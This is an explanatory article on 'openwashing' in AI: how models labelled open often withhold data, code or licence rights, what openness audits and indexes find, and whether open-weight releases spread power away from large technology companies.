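# Openwashing in AI: the charge that "open" labels hide partial release and concentrated power

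## What can be released of an AI model, and what openwashing alleges

Openwashing means claiming the credit or the legal benefits of openness for a product that is largely closed. In AI, critics accuse developers of openwashing for calling a model "open" or "open source" while withholding its training data, its training code, or some of the rights to use it. The critics argue that the label overstates what the developer released, and that open releases do little to spread power beyond the large technology companies.

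The claim that an "open" label hides a partial release and the claim that it hides concentrated power need different evidence, and either can be true without the other. Testing the first means comparing the announcement with the released files and the licence. Testing the second means finding out who can afford to train and run models, and who profits when others build on them. A small laboratory might publish everything and label it accurately, yet still rent its computers from a large technology company. A mislabelled model might still let a start-up avoid relying on a large company's paid service. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) made both claims against the AI industry in *Open (For Business)*, and later critics have often made them together.

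### The parts of a model

A language model or image generator consists mainly of weights, the numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. A training program sets these numbers, adjusting them step by step to improve the model's performance as it works through a very large body of text or images. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further to adapt it to a task or style, such as answering questions in a way people rate highly. Training and running a model both require processing power, known as compute.

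Each stage leaves something behind that the developer can publish or keep. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, list ten components, down to the know-how in engineers' heads, which nobody can upload. The ones that matter most in disputes over openness, together with the licence and hosted access, are these:

| Part | What it is | What an outsider can do with it |
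|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text, images or other material the model learned from | Inspect it for bias or private material; with the training code and enough compute, train a model on it again |
| Data-processing code | Programs that gather, clean and load the data | Rebuild the data pipeline, or put new data into the same form |
| Training code | The program that defines the model's structure (its architecture) and adjusts the weights | See how the training worked; with data and compute, repeat it |
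| Base weights | The numbers as they stand after the main training run | With the architecture, run the model, or adapt it before anyone else's fine-tuning has shaped it |
| Fine-tuned weights | The numbers after further training | Run the finished assistant straight away, or adapt it further |
| Documentation | Technical papers, training settings, test results, accounts of the people who rated or labelled data | Check the developer's choices and save time in repeating them |
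| Licence | The legal terms attached to any of the above | Use, change and share the parts lawfully, within the licence's limits |
| Hosted access | Use of the model on the developer's own servers, through a web page or a programming interface (API) | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes fine-tune; the developer can monitor all this and end it |

Few of these parts are useful alone. Weights are useless without the architecture, as Seger and colleagues point out, but anyone who has both can run or fine-tune the model with very little computing power. The only other part they need is inference code, the program that runs a trained model, which is easy to write. Downloading the weights therefore gives users most of the model's practical value. A model whose weights can be downloaded is called an open-weight model, whatever else its developer withholds. Users can keep their data on their own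 machines and avoid the developer's safeguards. For example, in 2023 anyone could remove the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of inference code.

People who are allowed to download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) warned that ordinary consumer machines were unlikely to support large models.

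Reproducing a model is much harder than running one. It takes the data, code and settings, as well as compute, which a developer can't release. Seger and colleagues estimated that the compute for training a leading model in 2023 cost $10 million to $100 million, and cited a projection of $1 billion to $10 billion in the following years. Even an outsider who can pay for the compute may end up with different weights that perform just as well. In this field, "reproducible" therefore tends to mean that someone else could repeat the procedure and get a comparable model.

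What must be released for inspection depends on what the inspector wants to know. Weights are enough to test how a model behaves and to look inside it, but explaining why it behaves that way often requires the training data. Solaiman groups the parts of a system by whether they give access to the model, help analyse its risks, or help replicate it. She notes that these groups overlap, since training data is useful for both analysis and replication.

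### Why software has a simpler test

Ordinary software avoids most of this complication. A programmer writes source code, which a computer runs either directly or after automatic translation. The code shows how the program works, and programmers edit it to change the program. Anyone who has the code and a licence that permits changes can therefore study the program, modify it and run the new version.

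That is why the Open Source Definition could be a checklist for licences. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation, maintains the definition, which dates from 1998 and has ten criteria. They require access to the source code, free redistribution and permission to make modified versions, and they forbid discrimination against persons, groups or fields of activity. A licence that excludes a competitor or bars use in some line of business therefore fails, whatever else it permits. The Initiative also approves individual licences, so a buyer who knows which licence a program uses can check whether it is approved.

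The term "open source" was new in 1998. The older free software movement, which meant "free" as in freedom rather than price, made openly moral demands. *Openness Hype and Open Washing* (Greve, 2024) describes how free software activists link transparent code to an egalitarian society, while open source advocates treat the choice of licence as a pragmatic engineering decision. Part of this division persists in the argument over AI. Some people treat "open" as a licensing term and ask whether a model's licence qualifies, while those who take it as a promise about society also ask whether the release left anyone freer, and may be disappointed even when the licence qualifies.

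The checklist is hard to apply to AI models because it is unclear what counts as "source". Seger and colleagues observe that the word could refer to the inference code or to the training code, and that a developer can share either one without the other. Weights and training data are separate components too. The weights are what runs, but they don't fully match either source code or compiled code. Nobody wrote them, and nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code. They are still more useful than compiled code, because fine-tuning lets an outsider change a model's behaviour substantially without knowing how the developer made it.

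The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) assesses open weights against the four freedoms of the free software movement, which are to use, study, modify and share without asking permission. Weights give users some of these freedoms, and only in part. Users can run a model locally and fine-tune it, but they cannot fully study it, and their ability to modify it is limited without the training code and the data (or a detailed account of the data). The Initiative is an advocate in this dispute, but it gives a good example. Researchers working with Olmo, a language model from the non-profit institute Ai2, inserted new information into the training data and watched how the model memorised or forgot it as training went on. They could not have done this with the finished weights alone. They also needed the full dataset and copies of the model saved at different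 points in training, both of which Ai2 had published.

Whether training data must count as source code remains in dispute. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the argument that the data resembles source code because the weights encode its statistical properties, and the counterargument that privacy, licensing and consent can prevent developers from publishing it. The Open Source Initiative's October 2024 definition of open source AI requires detailed information about the data but not always the data itself.

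Widder and colleagues stress that even with complete code and documentation, a reader cannot predict exactly how a model will perform in a given setting. Code is a much better guide to how ordinary software will perform.

### Degrees of release

If no single part settles the matter, one alternative is to drop the yes-or-no question. Solaiman, writing from the AI company Hugging Face, looked at the generative systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022 and arranged their release methods along a gradient of six steps:

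- Fully closed. Nobody outside the developer can use the system. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher were examples.
- Gradual or staged. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, while it and outside partners studied the risks.
- Hosted. Users send inputs to the developer's servers through a simple interface, as they did with the image generator Midjourney.
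- Cloud-based or API access. Outsiders can connect their own programs to the model and sometimes fine-tune it, as with GPT-3.
- Downloadable. Outsiders get the model itself, but the developer withholds other components, such as the training dataset.
- Fully open. Every component is public. Solaiman's examples include GPT-J, from the research collective EleutherAI, and BLOOM, which more than a thousand researchers built together.

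More open releases along this gradient allow more outside scrutiny but less control over misuse. Solaiman saw a tension between concentrating power and containing risk, and did not present full openness as right for every system. Developers can also limit access to selected users at several of the steps. Limits on downloads can be bypassed, because an approved user can pass on the files.

Disputes over openwashing mostly concern the last two steps of the gradient. Seger and colleagues note that people apply "open source" to both. The downloadable step in particular covers very different bundles of parts. The gradient also ranks access, not legal rights, so two models can share a step even if one has a licence that permits everything and the other's licence, like that of Meta's Llama 2, does not. Judging a label therefore requires checking each part and the licence as well as the model's position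 on the gradient.

### Where the word comes from

Complaints about misuse of the label "open source" predate the word "openwashing". According to the Open Source Initiative's *Will The Real Open Source CRM Please Stand Up?*, companies that misused the term had generally backed down when someone pointed it out. But from about 2006, some vendors began to argue that they had as much right as the Initiative to define it. Others insisted that their licences met the definition and that the Initiative's board was being obtuse.

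Most accounts credit "openwashing" to Michelle Thorne in 2009, and her blog confirms the date. That March she applied the word to Berlin's marketing agency, whose slogan invited people to "be open" although its terms of use did not. By the start of June she was describing openwashing, on the model of greenwashing, as marketing that presents a product as open "although it is not", with Coca-Cola's "Open Happiness" campaign as her example. Masson (2015), in *What is openwashing*, named her as the first to define the word "as far as I know". He also recalled "fauxpen", a rival term from the same year that caught on less.

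The term was in use in the software industry by 2012, when Red Hat accused VMware and Microsoft of openwashing their cloud products. That same year the writer Audrey Watters, whom Owen Boswarva quotes on his open-data blog, defined openwashing as firms keeping up an appearance of open source and open licensing for marketing purposes while their practices stay proprietary.

Open-data campaigners also used the word "openwashing". Christian Villum, of the Open Knowledge network, objected when a Danish magazine held up Google Maps as a model of shared data. Hundreds of thousands of apps and businesses relied on the service, but none of them could download the underlying data, alter it or run it on their own servers. He argued that the data was available but not open. Participants at a session in Madrid in October 2016, just before an international open data conference, used the word more broadly.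 Brandusescu (2016), who moderated the session, reported that they applied it to governments that release information about contracts without saying who bid or how the money was spent. Heimstädt (2017), in *Openwashing*, studied open-data programmes in New York, London and Berlin and found that organisations kept control by leaving out some data or some audiences, bending information to influence what it conveyed, or producing new information for a chosen public.

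By 2023 people were applying the word to AI. Seger and colleagues used a definition nearly identical to Watters's, and Widder and colleagues used the word for systems that offer little more than an API or a download. Smith and colleagues now describe open-washing as selective disclosure that earns a good reputation without meaningful reproducibility, accountability or "redistribution of power". Unfortunately, that last phrase makes the claim about power part of the definition, so a charge about labels depends on the outcome of an economic argument.

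### What a charge of washing has to show

Without that addition, the charge has three elements: a claim of openness, a shortfall from what the claim implies, and a benefit to the claimant. FORRT's *Open washing*, a glossary entry for researchers, covers the claim and the benefit, which it describes as a perception of rigour or prestige. Boswarva adds the shortfall, describing organisations that seek kudos without meeting minimum criteria.

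The exact wording of the claim matters. A developer that advertises "open weights" and publishes the weights has done what it claimed, even if it publishes nothing else. "Open source" can be compared with a definition that has stood since 1998, but there is almost no standard for "open" alone. Thorne thought this explained why the term was so easy to abuse, but also saw that it made things difficult for critics. She asked what standing a small gathering in Berlin had to define openness for the world.

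An accusation of openwashing should name the standard that the release fails to meet. Riehle (2024), in *What is "openwashing" (in software)?*, argues that critics of software companies often lack one. In his account, supporters of community projects use the word to shame commercial firms for keeping sole control over the development of software that has an open-source licence. But the Open Source Definition covers only the software and its licence, not how the software is developed. If Riehle is right about those cases, the firms met the published standard and their critics were applying a different one. Critics of AI models can easily make the same mistake by moving from the licence to the data to the developer's market power without saying that the standard has changed.

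Benefit is often the element with the least direct evidence. It may be reputation, customers, unpaid improvements by outside developers, or lighter regulation. Seger and colleagues say only that such releases are likely to bring economic, strategic and reputational gains, and that a company can easily incorporate outside innovations into its own products.

Writers disagree about whether the charge of openwashing should include intent to deceive. *Openwashing* (2011), from the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, attributed the practice to the profit motive or to ignorance of how open source works. Brandusescu allowed that organisations might not realise they were doing it. *Open Washing* (McKinney, Montiel and Brandusescu, 2018) counted negligence as well as deliberate conduct, but excused well-meaning public servants who lack the resources to do better. Keeping intent separate is practical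 because announcements, files and licences are public, while motives mostly are not. It also allows for cases where the people who praise a release are not the people who made it. McKinney and colleagues mention the minister who oversells the honest, limited work of officials, and a marketing department can do the same with the work of a research team that documented its model accurately.

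## Audits of releases: what models called open withhold

Openness audits check whether a model is as open as its label implies. For each part of the model, the auditor records what the developer published and links to the evidence.

In July 2023 Andreas Liesenfeld, Alianda Lopez and Mark Dingemanse launched Opening Up ChatGPT, a website that ranked chatbots by openness in a public table. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) call it the first global openness index for language models fine-tuned to follow instructions. It soon covered more than 50 models from over 25 providers. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, both at Radboud University in the Netherlands, then used an extended version of its checklist for a systematic survey.

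### The 2024 survey

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, examined 40 text generators and six image generators called "open" or "open source". They chose both well-known models and small academic ones, so the systems were not a random sample of the market. For comparison, they added two closed OpenAI products, ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E.

The audit graded each text generator on 14 dimensions. Five cover whether the developer released the source code and the data and weights for both the base model and the fine-tuned one. Six cover documentation, from code comments to peer-reviewed papers, and the last three cover software packaging, API access and the licence. Each dimension was graded open (1 point), partial (0.5) or closed (0), and all 14 counted equally. Every grade links to public evidence, and outsiders can propose corrections.

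To show how its method works, the survey compares BloomZ, from the large research collaboration BigScience, with Llama 2, from Meta. Both models were labeled "open source".

| Part | BloomZ | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Code for training, fine-tuning and running the model | Only scripts for running it |
| Base training data | Documented in great detail | Described as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" |
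| Fine-tuning data | A named and documented collection of prompts | Over a million human comparisons of answers, undisclosed |
| Weights | Openly available | Available after an access request |
| Papers | Several, some peer-reviewed, including an estimate of the carbon footprint | One company preprint (a paper without peer review) |
| Datasheet (a standard description of a dataset) | Yes | No |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, an approved open source licence, for the code; a Responsible AI Licence for the weights | Meta's own Community Licence |

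Liesenfeld and Dingemanse concluded that only BloomZ could substantially claim to be open source, while Llama 2 was "at best" open-weight. BloomZ is plainly more open in its code and data, but the licences are harder to separate because both restrict harmful uses. BloomZ's licence obliges users to state that generated text comes from a machine, whereas Llama 2's only forbids them to present it as human work. Llama 2's licence also requires any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released to ask Meta for separate permission. A strict application of the Open Source Definition to the weights would rule out both licences. BloomZ did better because it was open in many other respects.

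OLMo, BloomZ and AmberChat ranked highest in the full table, and their makers had worked hard to publish data, code and documentation. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators offered little besides weights. All the big commercial developers in the survey (Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral) ranked low, as did many smaller projects that had built on their models and inherited their gaps in disclosure. Among the six image generators, Stable Diffusion stood out for its openness, which allowed outside researchers to examine the datasets behind it and find legal problems and deeply offensive material.

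The survey also describes "release by blogpost", in which a company announces a model in a blog post or press release that praises its openness. The announcement includes a table of benchmark scores against selected competitors, which looks scientific, but no peer-reviewed paper follows and there is often little technical documentation. Meta introduced Llama 2 as "the next generation of our open source large language model", and Mistral wrote that it had "the best open source models". Headlines in *Wired* and *Fortune* then repeated the label for Llama 3. This is good evidence that the label spread further than the facts about the release, but weaker evidence of motive. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse write that vague descriptions of training data were "obviously designed to evade legal scrutiny", which is plausible given the copyright disputes over such data, but they infer this from the vagueness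 itself.

### How the scoring affects the verdict

A model's total openness score depends on how much each dimension counts, which the evidence can't settle. A hypothetical model might be open on two dimensions (its base weights and its fine-tuned weights), partial on four and closed on eight. With equal weighting, it earns 2 + (4 × 0.5) = 4 points out of 14, or 29%. If a regulator who cares most about training data counts the two data dimensions double, and the model is closed on both, its score falls to 4 out of 16, or 25%. If the base and fine-tuned weights count double instead, it gets 6 out of 16, or 38%, and if they are all that counts, the model is fully open.

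Liesenfeld and Dingemanse expect companies to lobby for whichever dimensions are easiest to satisfy. They regard a verdict based on one feature, such as downloadable weights or an open licence, as among the most effective methods of openwashing. Equal weighting is also a choice, and it gives a peer-reviewed paper the same value as the whole training dataset, which few users would agree with. The individual grades are therefore more informative than the total.

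The grades for training data need the most caution. The survey describes its own assessment of this data as "relatively superficial". Even the developers of the most open models in the survey only described their data and did not share it, sometimes because of licensing restrictions. The descriptions often gave little detail on how developers had filtered the data and fed it into training, and large datasets combine and edit so many sources that an outsider can hardly retrace the steps. An "open" grade for data in 2024 therefore did not mean that a reader could download all of the model's training data.

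### What the newer indexes show

The survey's table is out of date, but the project continues as the European Open Source AI Index. It dropped packaging and API access and now uses 12 features. Its list of 27 August 2026 has 123 entries.

OLMo ranks fourth on that list, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 66th, Llama 4 86th, Mistral Large 3 96th, and Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, last. Long runs of entries appear in reverse alphabetical order, which suggests tied scores, so models ten places apart may have the same score.

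OLMo ranked first in July 2025. The models now above it include Apertus, from the public Swiss AI Initiative, and YuLan-Mini, from a Chinese university school. When the European Open Source AI Index (2025) added YuLan-Mini, it found the model open on nearly all measures, including the data for the base model. Fully open releases have continued, though the best-known developers rarely make them.

DeepSeek R1 became famous in January 2025, partly for being "open source". Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) found that DeepSeek had published the model's weights and described its architecture in detail, but withheld the training data and most of the training code. They called the model "open weights" and judged it slightly more open than Llama.

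The rankings of Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3 can mislead someone choosing a model. Llama 4 ranks higher, probably because Meta published a fuller model card (a standard summary of a model) and a general account of its data, which includes public Facebook and Instagram posts. But a business that wants to modify and sell a model has more freedom with Mistral's. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry, anyone can download the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, though Mistral provides no training code or information on training data. The index's *Llama 4* entry records that users must accept Meta's own licence and hand over personal details before they get the weights.

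Liesenfeld (2025) accused Mistral of openwashing over this release, for conflating "open-weight" with "open-source". A few months earlier, Dingemanse (2025) had reported that Mistral and others had retreated to the more precise term "open weights", which would have been accurate for this release. Because the index's evidence is public, readers can also find its errors. In April 2026, the link supporting its verdict on Mistral's model card led to a model from another company, MiniMax.

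Proton advertised the code of its assistant, Lumo, as "fully open source", and Dingemanse called Lumo the least open "open" assistant the index had ever listed. Proton replied that Lumo was a service running on several open models, including OLMo, rather than a model itself. Dingemanse answered that the only open code he could find was for the mobile and web apps. Proton had not published Lumo's standing instructions or the method that decides which model handles a query, so users could not tell what they were getting. He conceded that Lumo might not be unified enough to belong in the index. Lumo's last place is therefore fair criticism of Proton's advertising, but it is not a good basis for comparing Lumo with models that people can download.

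Liesenfeld and Dingemanse campaign for openness, but others have reached similar results. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, built a separate index covering weights, data and methods. OLMo scored highest at 89, NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano scored 67, and no model got full marks. Developers released weights far more often than data or methods. The Open Data Institute studied 22 models for data transparency only and rated five providers highly.

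The Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published in 2023, measures how much developers disclose rather than how much they release. A company can explain its data practices in detail and still keep its weights private. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse object that the 2023 edition relied partly on interviews and did not allow challenges to individual data points.

### Classes, licences and the data requirement

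The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which has 17 components by RedMonk's count, sorts releases into three classes. The lowest, Open Model, covers the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation. Open Tooling adds the code for training, testing and running the model, and Open Science adds the training data and a fuller research record. A release must have everything in a class to qualify for it, so good papers can't make up for missing code as they can under a points system. The drawback is that two releases in the same class may still differ a good deal.

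Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) applied a stricter test to sixteen notable releases in August 2026 and found that none came with "the data recipe the OSI definition asks for". The ten points Mozilla lists beneath this result do not support it, because they come from the Open Source Definition for software and do not mention training data. The finding does make sense under the separate Open Source AI Definition, which contains the data requirement.

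The result also depends on which releases were sampled. In its introduction, Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a model's weights, data and training code. A sample with several such models would presumably have given a different result, so "none of sixteen" applies to prominent releases, not to all available ones.

Models look more open when judged by their licences alone. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) says that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a licence the Initiative approves, but that this doesn't mean they meet the Initiative's Open Source AI Definition.

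Many uploaders of lesser-known models don't state a licence. Gabriel Toscano of Duke University studied the information attached to models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and presented preliminary results at the session described in the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*. More than half of the sampled models had an unknown licence, and the overwhelming majority derived from larger models. Apache 2.0 was the most common approved licence. A blank licence field leaves users unsure of their rights, but it isn't openwashing by itself, since the uploader may never have called the model open. The attached information also doesn't show whether a stated licence is valid for a model built on someone else's.

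### Users who knew what was missing

An audit can establish that a part of a release is missing, but not why the developer withheld it, how much users need it, or whether the label misled anyone. Releases from a company hiding copyright problems and from a small team without time to write documentation may be missing the same parts.

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about users from r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run and adapt models on their own machines. The researchers used software to group 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025 by topic, then selected heavily discussed threads on the relevant topics for close reading. One researcher coded the threads and discussed the interpretation with the team. The paper gives the final sample as 134 posts in one place and 124 in another.

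Some members, whom the researchers call purists, wanted to protect the term "open source" but disagreed about what it required. One camp demanded the data and code needed to rebuild a model. The other argued that open source software never had to include every asset, such as its icons, and that weights were such assets. This camp considered open code for running a model enough, even if users had to supply their own weights.

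The pragmatists cared about what they could do with a release. They knew that training data and code were missing, but they could not afford to retrain a large model anyway, and one called the source of a language model "economically useless". Some thought the commercial limits in restrictive licences were too high to affect an individual or a typical business. They valued having the weights because they could keep private data on their own machines and avoid unannounced changes to a hosted service. One member used a local model in therapy work to protect patients' privacy.

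Partial releases also gave members something to build on. When one member shared a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM but lacked the means to train larger versions, others donated computing power and produced them. Members knew that companies had commercial reasons for releasing weights, and did not consider them malicious as long as both sides benefited.

Lee and colleagues conclude that critics should use the charge of openwashing more precisely, since nobody had hidden the gaps from this community. That is a fair objection to any claim that partial releases always deceive their users, but it doesn't extend far beyond the forum. Its members were enthusiasts who debated licences and training data for pleasure, and the researchers read the busiest threads without measuring how common each view was. A journalist repeating a press release, or an official buying software for a school, may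 know much less about what a model called "open source" withholds.

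## Studies of resources, business and use: whether open models spread power

Widder and colleagues argue in *Open (For Business)*, posted in August 2023 and revised for *Nature* in 2024, that even a complete and accurately labelled release usually leaves power where it was. They say an open AI system can offer transparency, which lets outsiders obtain and check the code, documentation and data; reusability, which gives them the practical means and the licence to use those parts themselves; and extensibility, which lets them build on a finished model, for example by tuning it for a particular job.

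They argue that maximal openness is necessary for a level playing field in AI, but not sufficient. They take no position on whether openness is good or bad in general, and they accept that open models allow reuse and some auditing. Examples of useful open models therefore don't refute this argument. A critic would have to show that openness alone had levelled the field, or that the field could be level without openness.

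### Five resources and who controls them

The argument rests on a survey of what it takes to build and run a large model.

Development frameworks are libraries of ready-made code for building models. The two dominant ones in 2023 were Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow, both of which are open source. PyTorch belongs to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, but Meta still helped to fund it, and three of its four lead contributors worked at Meta (the fourth used to). Widder and colleagues argue that a framework lets its sponsor set the standards that outside developers work to, which makes those developers' models easy to fit into the sponsor's products. TensorFlow also steers developers towards the chips that Google rents out through its cloud business. Still, the frameworks give their sponsors influence more than control. OpenAI's GPT models worked with PyTorch, and OpenAI still got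 ahead of Meta.

Compute matters most to the argument. Nvidia makes most of the chips used for training. It also makes CUDA, the proprietary software that most developers use to program them. A few large cloud companies rent the chips out. Running a model is also expensive. Widder and colleagues cite what they call an "armchair estimate" that a week of running ChatGPT cost more than training GPT-4, the model behind it. Stanford researchers built Alpaca, a model small enough to run on a laptop, but took down their public chatbot partly because it cost too much to run.

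Data looks easier to share. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes a huge collection of web pages, which Amazon hosts, and EleutherAI published a dataset called the Pile. But turning such material into good training data takes a lot of work. BLOOM's developers combined 498 datasets and filtered them partly by hand. Opening data can also weaken its owners' power. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, keeps its language recordings under a licence based on guardianship because it expects richer outsiders would gain more from an open release than Māori would.

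Labour receives the least attention. Companies hire people, often through contractors, to label data, compare a model's answers and screen out disturbing material. OpenAI's contractor Sama, for example, paid workers in Kenya low wages to read violent and abusive text. Developers publish little about this work, and Widder and colleagues observe that critics rarely count that lack of disclosure as a form of closedness.

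The models come from the few organisations that can afford the other four resources. Most outsiders fine-tune what those organisations release, so they inherit decisions made during training. The exceptions in 2023 depended on unusual help. BLOOM's makers trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and EleutherAI relied on donations and sponsors, including Google.

### How companies profit from openness

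Widder and colleagues use four older cases to explain why a company would give valuable software away or support it:

- IBM invested $1 billion in the open source operating system Linux in 1999, largely to weaken Microsoft.
- Google bought the phone system Android in 2005 and opened it in 2007. App developers came, and their apps attracted phone buyers.
- Amazon started selling DocumentDB, its own version of the open source database MongoDB, in 2019. The head of the MongoDB company had complained that cloud firms took all the value of open source and gave nothing back.
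- Meta released PyTorch in 2017. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told investors in 2023 that PyTorch had become an industry standard, which made it easier to integrate outside work into Meta's products.

The Amazon case is less clear than the others. The paper describes DocumentDB both as a reimplementation and as a fork, and only a fork copies the original code. The company that lost out was also a for-profit business, like Amazon, though volunteers had contributed to its database.

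The fifth case, OpenAI, concerns openness as marketing. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that encouraged staff to publish their work and promised to share its patents. It never offered open governance or access to its compute. In 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company, whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and took $1 billion from Microsoft. When it introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the architecture, the training method and details of the data, citing competition as well as safety. Widder and colleagues go too far when they describe OpenAI as effectively a division of Microsoft, which had invested in it but not bought it. But OpenAI's history does show that a founding promise of openness does little to bind a company that later needs a great deal of money.

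These cases are good evidence of selfish motives, but the motive doesn't determine the effect. IBM backed Linux to hurt Microsoft, which also gave everyone else a stronger alternative to Microsoft's products. Android had mixed effects. The UK's competition authority found in 2022 that Google and Apple had an effective duopoly in mobile systems. Android's open licence had encouraged competition among app makers but hadn't made it easier to build a rival operating system.

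Open-weight models could work in a similar way, with a few companies training them and many competing to adapt and host them. For example, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. The next day, *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price tracker ModelIndex.ai, listed five companies hosting it, none of them one of the big three cloud providers. A customer who dislikes one host can move to another and keep the same model, which is impossible when only the developer runs it. All five charged $1.25 per million tokens of input and $4.25 per million of output (a token is a word or part of one). One day's prices don't show whether the hosts will compete on price later, but scarce training compute doesn't rule out competition among them.

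### The case that open models spread power

Widder and colleagues also report more favourable views of openness than their own. The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Jim Waldo wrote that an era of "LLM democratization" had begun. They said small models had become effective, and anyone could customise an existing one on a mid-priced laptop in a few hours, whereas training a new one took thousands of machines. More people could therefore experiment, including people who weren't seeking a profit.

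Widder and colleagues accept the point about laptops but think it describes a narrow kind of innovation. Someone still has to train the original model, and anyone who wants to serve an adapted version to the public usually has to rent a large company's computers. Outsiders who improve the model also do free product development for the company that made it. A Google engineer made the same point in a leaked memo about Meta's first LLaMA model, which had spread online a week after Meta gave it to selected researchers. Because most open projects were building on LLaMA, the engineer wrote, Meta had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor".

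Meta benefits from outsiders' free labour, but its competitors can also use the improvements those outsiders publish. A small firm that adapts a model for its own customers also benefits from that work.

LAION, a non-profit that builds open datasets and models, argued in an open letter about the EU's AI Act that small businesses could fine-tune an existing open model instead of buying access from a large firm. Widder and colleagues reply that such products are "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" because they run on large companies' infrastructure and keep the core design those companies chose. That is a fair description of dependence on a supplier, but a business that holds a copy of the weights is less dependent than one that rents access, because it can keep using them after the developer raises its prices or withdraws the model.

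The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan worried about everyone relying on the same few AI systems. They argued that requiring developers to have a government licence would encourage such a monoculture, and that open source AI offered more variety. The reply is that the monoculture already exists, and that a handful of popular open models would create the same single points of failure as a handful of closed ones. Later figures give this reply some support. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, by March 2026. An undetected flaw in Qwen could pass into many of them. But outsiders can examine the weights for flaws, and nobody has to accept an update.

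### Who downloads and uses open models

None of these writers had much data on use in 2023. There is a good deal more now, though each measure counts something different:

| Measure | Finding | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face | Chinese models accounted for 41% over the year to March 2026 and had passed American ones | Automated systems download the same files repeatedly; one copy may serve a million people or nobody |
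| Requests through OpenRouter | DeepSeek took first place from Google on 3 August 2026, after Google had held it for 51 weeks | A one-line question counts as much as a long programming job |
| Tokens through OpenRouter | Eight of the top ten models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese developers built seven of the eight | This is a ranking of models, not open models' share of all tokens |
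| Mozilla and SlashData's 2026 survey of developers | 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones; half used both | No measure of how heavily they used either |

OpenRouter passes developers' requests on to many different models. The OpenRouter figures here, which come from Mozilla, cover only that traffic. They leave out people who use ChatGPT's own app and companies that buy directly from a developer, which probably makes closed models look less popular than they are. They also leave out models that people run on their own machines, which has the opposite effect.

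Published token shares can therefore differ widely and all be correct. One analyst may count a single routing service while another estimates the whole market. Models that write out long chains of reasoning use more tokens for the same question. Some models have unclear licences, so analysts must decide whether to call them open. Usage also changes quickly. DeepSeek's weekly requests on OpenRouter grew 12.6-fold in about a year while Google's tripled, so a share from 2025 is a poor guide to late 2026.

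When open models are priced lower, their share of revenue is also smaller than their share of tokens. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one and scored three points lower on a general index of ability. If open and closed models each handled half of all tokens, and every open model cost 60% of the closed price, open models would bring in 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 1), or 37.5%, of the revenue. At 30% of the closed price, their share would be 23%. The developer may not receive that money, since an outside host can charge for running the weights.

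Low revenue for open models means that customers save money and can use these models to bargain with closed developers. But closed developers can spend the revenue they collect on the next round of training, so a popular open model may do little to weaken them in the long run.

The survey partly tests the claim that the need for compute holds users back. Developers were 12 percentage points less likely to get open models into production than closed ones. Their most common complaint was high infrastructure or compute costs, but only 27% made it. Teams that had given up on open models complained of cost about as often as teams still using them, but mentioned operational trouble more often. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, concludes that better tools would help more than bigger budgets. That seems reasonable for ordinary business use, but it doesn't apply to training a leading model.

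Power has both spread and moved to other large firms, at different stages. More organisations now train models that many people want, and several of the leading ones are Chinese. Some are giants, such as Alibaba, while DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are start-ups. Baidu, a large Chinese search company, went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025. The Chinese releases have also put pressure on Western developers, including OpenAI, to offer open models of their own. Customers have more suppliers to choose from in 2026 than in 2023, but nearly all are well-funded companies.

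Adaptation looks more widely spread. Hugging Face reports that industry's share of downloads fell from around 70% before 2022 to about 37% in 2025, while independent developers' share rose from 17% to 39%. Many of these independents compress or modify a large company's model and upload the result, so downloads of a compressed version of Qwen, which Alibaba trained, can count towards an independent developer. Independents have real influence because they decide which versions run on ordinary hardware, but they depend on someone else for the next base model. Downloads are also highly concentrated, with the 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of the total, receiving 49.6% of them.

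### Moonshot and the supply of chips

In 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, came close to the best American models and beat them on some coding tests. This is evidence against a strict reading of the claim about compute made by Widder and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that, with few exceptions, only a few large technology companies could create and deploy large AI systems from start to finish.

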